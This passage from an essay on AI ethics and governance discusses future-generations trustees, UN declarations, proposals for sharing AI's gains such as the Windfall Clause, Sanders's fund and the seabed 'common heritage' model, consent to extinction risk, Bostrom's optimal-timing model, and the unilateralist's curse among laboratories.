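| Wales | Future Generations Commissioner (under a 2015 law) | Advise and support public bodies | The office continues, but critics want it to have more power |

The Israeli commission had more influence than its formal powers suggest. According to the United Nations report, it could delay legislation, much as a filibuster does in the US Senate, because it needed time to collect information and assess a bill. The commission lasted for only one commissioner's term.

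The Hungarian commissioner's strong powers did not last long either, though these two cases don't prove that strong trustees provoke their own abolition. Hungary merged all four parliamentary commissioners' offices at the same time, and a deputy in the new office is still responsible for protecting future generations.

The Welsh law sets seven goals for public bodies and makes the commissioner a "guardian for the interests of future generations", according to the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. Two years after the law took effect, auditors found some good examples of public bodies working differently but wanted more action, according to the BBC's *What has the Future Generations Act done for Wales?* In March 2026, a parliamentary committee found that progress was mixed and that public bodies still put short-term budget pressures first, the Senedd reports in *Landmark Future Generations Act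 failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026). The committee also found that the law lacked the power to hold public bodies to account. Mick Antoniw, a former minister, thinks the commissioner has few if any powers to hold them to account, the Caerphilly Observer reports.

The commissioner's office gives a more favorable picture in *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026). In its survey of stakeholders, 86% had a positive impression of the office. This doesn't show that public bodies made better decisions. AI is now one of the office's areas of focus. The commissioner could advise a Welsh hospital about buying an AI system, but has no authority over frontier developers.

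A trustee for AI would be most useful before irreversible decisions. For example, it could have the power to demand a developer's test results and delay the publication of a dangerous model's weights for a few months, leaving the final decision to an elected government. The lawyer Edith Brown Weiss argued that each generation should preserve its successors' options. A trustee could ask whether a decision would leave later people able to change course, without having to guess what people in 2150 will want.

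### What states have promised

In 1997 the member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a declaration on present generations' responsibilities towards future ones. It calls on present generations to safeguard later people's needs and interests and to try to ensure that humankind continues, a responsibility close to Jonas's. The declaration also covers the environment, peace, culture and education. It states that scientific and technological progress should not harm life on Earth or endanger the survival of the human species. It doesn't mention AI, but an AI system that could kill everyone would clearly be covered by this wording.

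World leaders adopted another declaration, the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations*, at a summit in September 2024. They pledged to gain the benefits of "new and emerging technologies" and reduce the risks through effective and fair governance. They also promised to use scientific forecasts and assess the long-term effects of policies. The declaration defines future generations as those that do not yet exist, which excludes today's children. It does not mention AI either, though the pledge on technology plainly covers it. The leaders addressed AI directly in a separate agreement, the Global Digital Compact.

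Neither declaration is legally binding. In the 2024 declaration, states took note of a proposal for a UN envoy for future generations but did not commit to appointing one. They agreed to review their progress during the General Assembly session that begins in September 2028, but set no penalty for doing nothing. Citizens or legislators could still use the declaration to ask why a government approved an AI project without studying its long-term effects.

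### Does "humanity" hide who gains and who loses?

Critics of the word "humanity" object that it groups together people with very different interests. Andreas Malm and Alf Hornborg (2014), in *The geology of mankind?*, make this objection to the claim that humanity caused climate change, because a minority of people did most to create and run the fossil-fuel economy. Stakes in AI are also unequal. An investor may make a fortune from a model while a data worker who helped train it can barely pay her rent. Buddeberg argues that AI makes existing injustices worse, in some cases dramatically. Appeals to future generations can obscure these inequalities, because a company could claim that benefits to trillions of unborn people justify almost any harm to its workers.

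The historian Dipesh Chakrabarty wrote in *The Climate of History* (2009) that the climate crisis has no lifeboats for the rich. Malm and Hornborg answer that it does, since rich people can usually protect themselves better from floods and storms. Chakrabarty's argument seems stronger for AI if the danger is human extinction, because investors would die along with data workers. It is much weaker for lost jobs or unfair treatment by an algorithm, since money can pay for retraining or a lawyer.

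A better reply is that we can count everyone as a stakeholder without treating all stakes as equal, just as climate law gives all countries a common duty but asks more of some. The UN report applies this idea to people now alive through its condition that the poorest should not make sacrifices for the future. It adds that poverty often passes from parents to children, so the interests of poor people today and of those born later conflict less than they may seem to. If an AI company pays to retrain a worker whose job it has automated, her future children may benefit too.

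## Does everyone have a claim on AI's gains?

A person can have a claim to part of AI's gains without having a vote on what companies build. People give three main reasons for thinking everyone has such a claim: companies train AI models on what a vast number of people wrote and made, everyone bears some of AI's risks, and some resources belong to humanity in common.

### Models built from other people's work

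In June 2026 US senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to move half the stock of the largest American AI companies into a public fund. According to Financial Express' *50% tax on AI companies?* (2026), he argues that AI rests on the "collective knowledge of humanity", much of which companies used without permission or payment, so humanity should benefit from the wealth.

Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: The Right to AI* that people produce data together through social life, but a few organisations control how it is used. They compare data with the common resources studied by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, such as fisheries that fishers manage together. They warn of "data enclosure", in which a company trains a model on public material and then restricts or charges for the result. Community trusts could instead control training data and decide who benefits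 from it. Māori groups in New Zealand already have their own rules for sharing recordings and texts in their language.

The Māori example is persuasive because a definite community made the data and can make decisions about it. No such community made the English-language internet. Producing something together also doesn't by itself make people its collective owners. Slang, for example, is a social product that anyone may use. Mushkani and colleagues call for collective ownership of data in their abstract, but in an appendix summary they ask only for "communal oversight", which is easier to justify and would not entitle anyone to a dividend.

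Using someone's work without their agreement may wrong them, but the usual remedy is to stop or to pay what permission would have cost. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had already ruled that training a model on the books was lawful but keeping pirated copies was not. The settlement compensated the authors for the copying but gave them no stake in the company.

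Anyone who claims a share of the profits must also show that their contribution helped produce those profits. By this standard, someone who once posted about gardening contributed almost nothing, but without everyone's writing there would be no model. If companies paid each writer only for the difference that writer made, they would pay almost nothing in total for writing they could not do without. It therefore makes more sense to pay contributors as a group, perhaps through a tax, than to pay a royalty on every post. *Democratising AI* (2023) treats profit-sharing as partly a way to compensate people for centuries of work, but leaves open what further payments companies should make as their models keep earning money.

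This still leaves out people who contributed nothing, such as a newborn child or a farmer who has never been online. Payments to contributors would go mostly to people who had internet access and wrote in widely used languages. We could include the farmer by arguing that the most important part of the data is inherited. People now dead developed arithmetic, medicine and the languages themselves, and the farmer is as much their heir as any blogger. But bakers and bridge engineers also rely on inherited knowledge, so this argument seems to support taxing large fortunes in general more than it supports a special claim on AI.

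### Risk, work and reward

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) objects to a handful of companies keeping enormous profits from AI, partly because all of humanity will have borne the risk along the way. This reason does cover the farmer. Investors defend their own profits similarly, by pointing out that they could have lost their money.

Unlike an investor, who accepts a risk in return for a promised share and can lose only what she put in, the farmer agreed to nothing and could lose her life. That gives her the more serious complaint, but not obviously a claim to profits. A haulage company that endangers pedestrians owes them careful driving, and compensation if it injures them, but few people would say it owes them a share of its profits.

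The risk argument also gives the wrong amount. Suppose that a training run exposes each of 8.2 billion people to a one-in-a-million chance of death, and that $10 is a fair price for bearing it. The company would owe $82 billion whether it went on to earn a trillion dollars or went bankrupt. That is a charge for creating danger, and it would fall to nothing for a company with a perfectly safe and very profitable product. (Whether any payment could make such a risk acceptable is a separate question.)

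Investors and engineers have claims of their own. If nine out of ten AI start-ups fail, someone who invests equally in ten needs a tenfold return on the survivor just to break even, so a return of that size is not in itself unearned. Engineers can point to years of difficult work. But a thousandfold return probably owes a good deal to timing, weak competition and the publicly funded research that Sanders mentions. According to Business Report's *Bernie Sanders proposes national AI wealth fund*, critics warn that large public stakes could distort markets and discourage innovation. A scheme would be fairer to investors and less likely to deter them if governments announced it early and took little from ordinary returns.

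### The common heritage of mankind

The best-known attempt to give humanity a claim on a resource concerns the deep seabed. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, urged countries to treat it as common property. Lumps of metal ore called nodules lie on the ocean floor beyond any country's territory, and only a few rich countries were likely to have the technology to collect them.

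The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea largely adopted his idea. Its section *Principles Governing the Area* declares the international seabed and its minerals the "common heritage of mankind". No state or company may claim any part of them. All rights in the minerals belong to mankind as a whole, and the International Seabed Authority acts on mankind's behalf. Mining must benefit everyone, with particular attention to developing countries, and the Authority must share the proceeds equitably. The section gives no formula for sharing them.

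The convention also gave poorer countries a way into the industry. The Authority would have its own mining company, the Enterprise, and an annex required every applicant for a mining contract to agree to transfer technology. The United States and several other industrialised countries refused to join on these terms. Governments negotiated the *Agreement relating to the Implementation of Part XI of the UNCLOS* (1994) to bring them in.

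| | 1982 convention | 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The Enterprise's first mine | Member states had to help fund it | They have no duty to fund it, and the Enterprise must start through joint ventures |
| Technology | Miners had to accept a duty to transfer it | The duty no longer applies, and states promote cooperation instead |
| Payments by miners | The treaty itself set the fees | Rates must be similar to those for mining on land |

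The 1994 agreement also let certain groups of countries block decisions in the Authority's Council if most of a group's members objected. Mankind still held title to the minerals, but the agreement removed much of what would have made that title valuable to poor countries.

The International Seabed Authority's *A collective vision of a shared future* reports that the Authority's finance committee took up the rules for dividing the money in 2018. The committee has considered three formulas for payments to countries, and a Common Heritage Fund that would spend the money on knowledge and skills related to the ocean. The Authority has adopted neither approach. blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026) reports that the Authority's 172 members ended their annual session in the summer of 2026 without agreeing on rules for commercial mining. Forty-four years after the convention, the Authority has approved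 no commercial mining, so it has apparently had no mining revenue to pay out.

Payments may be small even if mining begins. Bombaka and Tippet found in *Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area* that current proposals would return almost nothing to developing countries, and most of the value would go to a few companies. Greenpeace, which campaigns against deep-sea mining, commissioned their study.

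The United States never joined the convention, and in January 2026 it issued a rule under which American companies can apply to mine the international seabed without the Authority's approval. The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) reports that one company applied the next day and expects the process to finish by early 2027. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that even a country outside the convention must prevent pollution and assess it in advance, because customary international law also requires this. He thinks these duties can be separated from the convention's bargain over who gets the minerals, which would make the duty to share easier to escape than the duty not to cause harm.

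### Where the seabed analogy breaks down

An AI model exists only because a company built it, whereas nobody made the seabed nodules. The nodules also lie outside every country, while a data centre is in a country whose government can tax it. Mining a nodule leaves less for everyone else, but copying an essay leaves the original intact. The writer may still lose income if people read the model's version instead. Governments also wrote the seabed rules before commercial mining began, whereas AI investors have already spent hundreds of billions of dollars.

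Public knowledge is a better candidate for common heritage than the models are, but it is hard to tell how much of a model's value comes from that knowledge and how much from chips and engineering. A fund for sharing AI's gains would also have little to share if the United States, which has most of the leading developers, stayed out, whereas the seabed system could at least begin without it.

Article 82, a less famous part of the convention, may be more useful. It requires coastal states to pay for exploiting the minerals of their continental shelf beyond 200 nautical miles, even though they control those minerals. They owe nothing for the first five years of production at a site, then 1% of the production's value, rising to 7% from the twelfth year. The Authority distributes the money, taking account of the needs of the poorest and landlocked countries. A similar treaty for AI could leave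 ownership with the companies and require each country to contribute a small percentage of its companies' revenue, so the treaty's supporters wouldn't need to prove that AI belongs to mankind.

### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that companies sign a binding promise to donate part of any extremely large profits they later make from AI. Companies could do this without a treaty. The rates would rise like those of an income tax, but the brackets would be based on the company's share of the world's economic output.

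| Annual profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this bracket that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It would pay nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% on the next $2,412 billion and 20% on the remaining $2,320 billion. In billions of dollars, that comes to

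0.01 × 2,412 + 0.20 × 2,320 = 488.12,

or just under 10% of its profit.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that directors can make a promise this large without violating their duty to act in their company's interests. American courts, they say, judge a decision by what was known when directors made it, and in 2019 profits on this scale were very unlikely, so the expected cost was low. This argument gets weaker as such profits become more likely, which is a reason to sign early.

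"The Windfall Clause" concedes that taxes might be better overall, because elected governments would decide how to spend the money. But the clause requires the consent of a few companies instead of a political majority, and it could pay people in countries that have no AI company to tax. The paper also raises the concern that companies would evade the clause, for example through clever accounting.

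### Foundation shares and public funds

OpenAI chose another method in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised anything above that to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. The foundation now gains from any rise in the share price, even if investors' returns are below the old cap. But its directors choose which causes to support, and a farmer in Malawi can't demand a payment from it.

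Sanders's bill would pay individuals from a fund of AI company stock. According to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI*, AI companies with annual revenue of at least $200 million would make a one-time transfer of half their stock to the fund, which would be worth about $7 trillion. It would pay out 5% a year, or more than $1,000 per American. People in other countries would get nothing, although Sanders bases the claim to AI's gains on the knowledge of all humanity. The New Republic also notes that the public would come to depend on the success of companies that may be eliminating its jobs.

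Futurism's *Bernie Sanders Announces Plan to Seize Half of AI Industry* reports that Sanders cites Alaska, which pays its residents a yearly dividend from oil revenue, as one precedent. Alaska owned the land under its largest oil field, so it was selling something it already owned. Public ownership of an AI company's stock would need a separate justification. Dividends from AI stock could also be smaller than hoped. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit.

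In *A Piece of the Machine* (2026), the British member of parliament Liam Byrne calls for a National AI Dividend Fund that would help build AI infrastructure as well as share the wealth. If the public pays for its stake, it has the same claim as any other investor and doesn't need any of the three arguments, but it could also lose money.

### What would each person receive?

If $1 trillion were available for all 8.2 billion people, each would get

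$1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 8,200,000,000 ≈ $122.

The table divides the other sums in the same way. The last row assumes world output of about $120 trillion, so the company would owe 1% of the $880 billion above the first threshold.

| Sum to share | Total | Per person worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion, shared once | $1,000 billion | $122 |
| One year's dividend from Sanders's fund | $350 billion | $43 |
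| The OpenAI Foundation's shares, at their October 2025 value | $130 billion | $16 |
| Windfall Clause payment by a company that earns $1 trillion this year | $8.8 billion | $1 |

Most people in rich countries would hardly notice $122, but it would cover at least 40 days for someone living on $3 a day, the World Bank's line for extreme poverty. If the trillion dollars went only to the roughly 800 million people below that line, each would get about $1,250, enough for more than a year. Equal payments fit the idea that everyone inherits human knowledge equally. The law of the sea gives some support to paying only the poorest, because it requires the Authority to give particular weight to the needs of developing countries.

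Profits are also only part of AI's gains. If AI helps researchers find a cheap malaria drug, the farmer may benefit far more from the drug than from a share of the developer's income. Sam Altman of OpenAI has suggested "universal basic compute", which would give free access to people who can't afford expensive AI tools. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which Mushkani and colleagues cite, supports a claim to benefits like these more directly than a claim to dividends. Its Article 27 gives everyone a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits, whether or not they contributed to it. The article also protects authors' material interests in their work, which gives writers some grounds for asking to be paid.

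## May a few people impose AI's risks on everyone?

Giving people a fair share of AI's gains may not justify risking their lives to produce them. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their companies have since built much more capable models, though nobody has asked the world's eight billion people whether they accept that risk.

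### The consent argument

The argument has three premises. It is wrong to expose people to a serious risk of death without their consent. A company that tries to build superintelligence exposes everyone to such a risk. Almost none of these people have consented. If all three are true, the company is acting wrongly, however good its intentions are.

Developers are badly placed to dispute the second premise, since their own leaders have said the danger is real. Risks are often acceptable when people can avoid them, as with skiing, or when victims can be compensated, as when a factory pays the neighbours it injures. Nobody can opt out of human extinction, and it would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation.

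In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, the philosopher Hansson (2018) sorts people by whether they bear a risk, benefit from it or decide about it. The chief executive of a frontier developer does all three, while a farmer in Malawi bears the risk and may benefit from it but has no part in the decision.

In October 2025 the signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The full text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, which also accuses technology companies of going ahead without "broad public consent". Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names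 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon among the signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* put the total at more than 50,000.

Public buy-in is a much weaker condition than consent. A referendum with 70% in favour would probably count as strong buy-in, but the other 30% would still face a risk they had voted against. The statement also doesn't specify which public has to agree, so the agreement of Americans alone might be enough to end the ban.

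The two conditions overlap, because if scientists agreed that superintelligence would be safe, people would have little danger left to consent to. Public support would then matter mainly for other reasons. The statement's introduction, which thezvi reproduces in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, mentions economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom, dignity and control. People could reasonably refuse such a future even if nobody died.

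The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, puts the complaint more personally. He writes in *Full speed ahead* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has more influence than almost anyone on whether Häggström lives to 65, yet Häggström has no comparable influence on Amodei.

### Why everyone can't have a veto

In 1974 Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of harm has to be before imposing it no longer violates someone's rights. If even the smallest chance violates them, hardly anyone may do anything. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that a stranger who drives through my town slightly increases my risk of dying. If we need each other's consent, I can stop her from driving there, and she can stop me from heating my house with coal because the smoke is bad for her lungs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) calls the result "a society of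 stalemates".

An obvious repair is to ignore risks below some limit, such as one in a million, but Nozick saw a difficulty. On the traditional view of rights, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. If a harm's small size doesn't excuse it, it is hard to see why its small probability should. A limit may still be sensible in practice, but the choice of number has to be justified by something other than rights.

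We could instead ask what people would agree to under fair conditions. John Rawls and John Harsanyi imagined people choosing the rules of a society without knowing what position they would have in it. Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible, while Harsanyi thought they would choose the highest average well-being. Harsanyi's people might accept a small risk of extinction for a large enough gain, but Rawls's would be much more reluctant. So before we can use hypothetical consent to decide about AI, we need to settle how people should choose under uncertainty, which is a large part of the original dispute.

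None of this makes AI's risks acceptable. Road accidents kill about 40,000 of 340 million Americans a year, or roughly 1 in 8,500. A 1% chance of death equals about 85 years of that risk, and any one driver contributes only a tiny fraction of the risk on the roads.

Hansson therefore starts from the view that everyone has a right not to face risks from other people's actions, and asks instead when other considerations override that right. This puts the burden of proof on whoever imposes the risk. Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, notes that few philosophers have tried to work out which risks are compatible with people's rights, and that their attempts remain sketches.

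### One gamble, several tests

Suppose a company is about to train a superintelligent system that has a 1% chance of soon killing everyone and a 99% chance of giving everyone ten more years of healthy life. Without the system, people would live another 40 years on average. These numbers are invented, and the real ones could be far better or worse.

The simplest test is to choose whatever has the greatest expected benefit. For the average person, this is

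0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 40 = 9.5 years,

so the company should go ahead. On these figures it should do so even if the chance of extinction was anything up to 20%.

The usual defence of this test is that it works well over many decisions. In Hansson's example, compulsory seat belts reduce expected road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300. Chance largely evens out over so many separate accidents, so the number of people the law actually saves is about 100 a year. But chance can't even out in this way when a decision might be humanity's last, because there may be no later decisions to offset a bad outcome.

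An expected-benefit test also doesn't account for who bears the risk. Hansson imagines a gas leak at a factory. The manager can send in a repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending him in means 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas means 10, so the test requires her to send him in. Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse, because it would be unfair to ask so much of one person.

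The answer can also change when we count people not yet born. Suppose the company could remove the danger by waiting until everyone now alive had died. Later generations would then get the extra years either way. Going ahead now would gain about 78 billion years for the 8.2 billion people alive, but it would also create a 1% chance of preventing every later birth. At present birth rates and life expectancy, people born over the next thousand years alone would live a total of about 9,500 billion years, and 1% of that is 95 billion. If those years count equally with the years of people now alive, the company should wait.

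Hansson's own test is whether a risk belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that benefits each person who bears the risk. He arrives at it by revising simpler rules. If a benefit to anyone could justify a risk, some people could exploit others. If each risk had to benefit each person who bore it, driving would again be wrong, because a stranger's trip doesn't benefit me. So he allows people to exchange risks. I accept the risk from a stranger's driving and she accepts the risk from mine, or I live near a factory that makes her medicine while she lives near one that makes my paint. He adds that the system must be fair, because a society could otherwise give all its dangerous jobs to a lower class that was only slightly better off than it would be with no society at all.

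The AI gamble could pass this test if the ten years reached everyone. If they reached only people with good health insurance, everyone else would bear the risk for nothing. Reciprocity is weaker here than on the roads, since the farmer cannot expose Amodei to a comparable risk in return. She would have to benefit in some other way, such as through cheap medicine or a share of the profits. Hansson's rule doesn't give her a vote, but it is hard to see how a system could stay fair if the people who bear its risks had no way to object.

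Contractualists compare individual people's complaints instead of adding them up. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it could reasonably be rejected by someone. Contractualists disagree about when to assess complaints. Johann Frick argues in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) for assessing them before anyone knows the outcome. At that point, each person faces a small chance of losing 40 years and a large chance of gaining ten. Nobody has much to complain about, so the company may go ahead.

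Other contractualists consider how people's lives actually turn out. Suppose a vaccine protects children from an illness but is certain to kill one child in a million. Each child's risk is tiny, but on this view the child who dies can complain about losing her whole life. Similarly, if the AI system killed everyone, each victim would have lost 40 years, and so would have a stronger complaint than someone who missed an extra ten. On this view, the company should therefore not go ahead. But the same reasoning seems to forbid driving, since some people certainly die each year so that others can travel conveniently.

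A defender of this view might discount the victims' complaints, because there is only a 1% chance of any victims. Each complaint then counts as 0.4 years, and the company may go ahead after all. But suppose each person faced a separate 1% risk, as with a drug that is dangerous to 1% of patients. About 82 million people would almost certainly die, so there would be no reason to discount their complaints, and going ahead would be wrong. The view would be stricter about 82 million near-certain deaths than about a 1% chance that everybody dies, though most people would probably say that extinction is worse.

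The table also shows what happens if only the richest billion people get the ten years.

| Test | Everyone gains ten years | Only the richest billion gain them |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's actual consent | Wrong if one person refuses | Wrong if one person refuses |
| Expected benefit to people now alive | Permissible: 78 billion years | Permissible: 6.6 billion years |
| Hansson's fair system | Permissible if the wider system is fair | Wrong |
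| Complaints assessed beforehand | Permissible | Permissible, unless sharing the gains was an option |
| Complaints assessed afterward, without a discount | Wrong | Wrong |

Hansson's test seems best overall. It allows driving, and it is the only one of the five whose result clearly depends on who benefits. Its weakness is that people can disagree at length about whether a system is fair.

Nobody knows that the chance of extinction is 1%, which is a problem for every test except actual consent. Hansson describes checking a revolver and finding it empty. I would say that I know it is empty, but I would reasonably refuse to let someone point it at my head and pull the trigger. When a mistake would be fatal, we demand more certainty than usual. A developer's estimate of 1% deserves the same caution, particularly if the developer would profit from going ahead.

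### The lives that delay would cost

Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to make people worry about extinction from AI, has recently made the opposing case. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing. Superintelligence might cure both. He thinks building it is more like having a dangerous operation for an otherwise fatal disease than like playing Russian roulette.

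His first model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He considers only people now alive, and assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it increases life expectancy when

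(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or when *x* is below about 97%. Most of this result comes from the 1,400 years. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

His second model allows for waiting while researchers make AI safer. Each year of delay adds about a 2.5% chance that a person dies before the launch. The table gives some of the optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

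| Yearly fall in AI risk | 5% risk now | 20% risk now | 50% risk now | 80% risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

A rough calculation supports the 8-month figure. Waiting a year would cut the risk from 20% to 18%, a gain of two percentage points. But people would also face a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch, which matters only in the 80% of cases where the launch would have succeeded, so the loss is also two points. There is little reason to wait much longer. Bostrom's formula also implies, though the table obscures this, that if safety improves by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%, whatever it was at the start.

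Other assumptions change the waiting times. If people value later years 3% less for each year of delay, the 8 months become 2.6 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the best choice is to launch at once. Bostrom thinks safety research would speed up for a while once researchers had a real system to study. He therefore favours moving quickly until such a system exists, then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it fully. He thinks the length of the pause should depend on test results. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, sums up the argument in his newsletter *Import AI 445*: slowing down might make sense at the very end, but is risky.

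Bostrom adds that people have different interests in timing. Someone who is old, ill or poor has less to lose and may not live through a long delay, so giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch. This complicates the consent argument, because a healthy person's veto might deprive a dying person of her only chance of a cure. The dying person's interests still count, even if one replies that killing people is morally different from failing to save them.

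He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Research might move to less careful countries or to the military. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance dangerously fast when it ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent, which is a concern for the Statement on Superintelligence because broad scientific consensus might never come. He prefers that a developer with a clear lead use some of it to take extra precautions, but admits that leads are now only a few months long. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

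### What the surgery comparison leaves out

A surgeon needs the patient's consent, but Jan Kulveit complained in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that in Bostrom's analysis a planner decides on the operation and the patient's preferences play no part. Some people don't want to live for centuries, or care more about whether the world continues after them. Bostrom answered that he had considered some such preferences. For example, a wish to protect one's children favours waiting, while a wish to save one's parents favours hurrying. This reply is about what people would want, and doesn't show that a company may act before they have said so.

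The first model also gives the same life expectancy for two very different launches. One has a 97% chance of killing everyone. The other is certain to kill 97% of people and lets the remaining 3% live for 1,400 years. Bostrom notes that we could read the risk in his model either way, and in both cases life expectancy rises from 40 years to 42. Hardly anyone would think the survivors' long lives justified the second launch.

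Several commenters objected that Bostrom had left out future people. He replied that he doesn't think only people alive now matter, and that he was working out what follows from one part of a more complicated view. The omission makes a large difference. Suppose the goal is for humanity to survive, and other dangers have a 0.1% chance of wiping it out each year. If AI risk falls by 10% a year, then by a calculation like Bostrom's, the best time to launch is when that risk is just under 1%, instead of 19%.

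*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) suggests that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to accept larger risks. This is a good reason not to leave the decision to a few people, since an ageing founder might sensibly accept a 19% risk for a chance to live for centuries, even though that risk would be far too high for humanity.

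Two other criticisms concern outcomes that Bostrom does not model fully. One commenter argued that a small group might use a superintelligent system to dominate everyone else forever, which could be worse than death. Another asked why he had not estimated the chance that medical research would defeat ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that progress in longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer, but notes that it has been slow.

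Häggström regards Bostrom's paper and a recent one by Amodei as arguments for speeding AI up, and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. (Amodei later signed the July 2026 letter that asked for tools to control the pace of development.) Häggström's judgment is harsh on Bostrom, whose proposal includes a pause at the most dangerous stage. Bostrom's paper is convincing on one point, that people will die because of waiting. But Bostrom asks when the world should launch superintelligence, and answering that would not give one company the right to decide for everybody.

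### Ten laboratories and one mistake

Even developers who care only about the common good can make a dangerous decision too often when each decides alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that some step, such as publishing a powerful model's weights, is in fact unsafe. Ten laboratories could each take it, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%. So the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

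1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 40%.

With *N* laboratories and a chance *p* of error, it is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. With 20 laboratories it would be 64%.

The unilateralist's curse is named after the "winner's curse" in auctions. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, explains that the winner may have paid too much, since all the other bidders thought the item was worth less. Similarly, the laboratory that goes ahead is the one with the most optimistic estimate. Bostrom and his colleagues mention Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have released rabbits, but one person's decision was enough.

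They recommend a "principle of conformity", under which anyone in this position should become less willing to act alone. The laboratories could, for example, share and discuss their evidence, although this may be slow, and the evidence itself may be dangerous to share. Each could also demand a larger margin of safety than it would if it were the only one able to act. To decide how large, it should imagine that all the others have decided against the step, and ask whether it would still trust its own judgement.

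Alternatively, they could defer to a law, an agreed decision-maker or a majority vote, even if they privately disagree with the result. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until a conference the following February could agree on safety rules.

A little deference among laboratories can greatly reduce the risk of a mistake. In the example, if a laboratory may take the step only when at least one other also judges it safe, the chance of a mistake falls from 40% to about 9%. If a majority of the ten must judge it safe, the chance falls to about three in a million.

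### When the curse misleads

The 40% is the chance that some laboratory takes a step if that step is unsafe, not the chance of a catastrophe. If one step in ten is unsafe, the chance that a given step is unsafe and some laboratory takes it is about 4%. But the laboratories will face many such decisions. If five of the steps are unsafe, the chance that some laboratory takes at least one of them is 92%.

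The assumption that errors are independent is more doubtful. AI developers read the same papers, hire from the same universities and use many of the same safety tests. If all ten made exactly the same mistakes, the chance that at least one went ahead would be only 5%, but a majority vote would not reduce it further, because they would all vote the wrong way together. The tiny figure for a majority vote is therefore much too low. Outside experts who use different methods might reduce the risk more than an eleventh similar laboratory would.

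Bostrom and his colleagues also assume that everyone acts for the common good. But a company that fears its rivals may take a step it knows is unsafe, and better estimates won't stop it. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* argues that the curse does not affect everyone who can act alone, because rational people who know they are fallible can allow for their own errors. This is reassuring only if developers do so, and competition gives them a reason not to.

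The principle is harder to reconcile with history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most of the people with access to them would probably have voted against it. Bostrom and his colleagues admit that people who defied the majority may have done more good than harm overall, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this its main objection. Bostrom and his colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that people in the past were often too deferential for other reasons. Neither point proves that unilateral action usually does harm. But people would survive a mistaken leak and could deal with its consequences, so Ellsberg's example does little to support a company that risks extinction.

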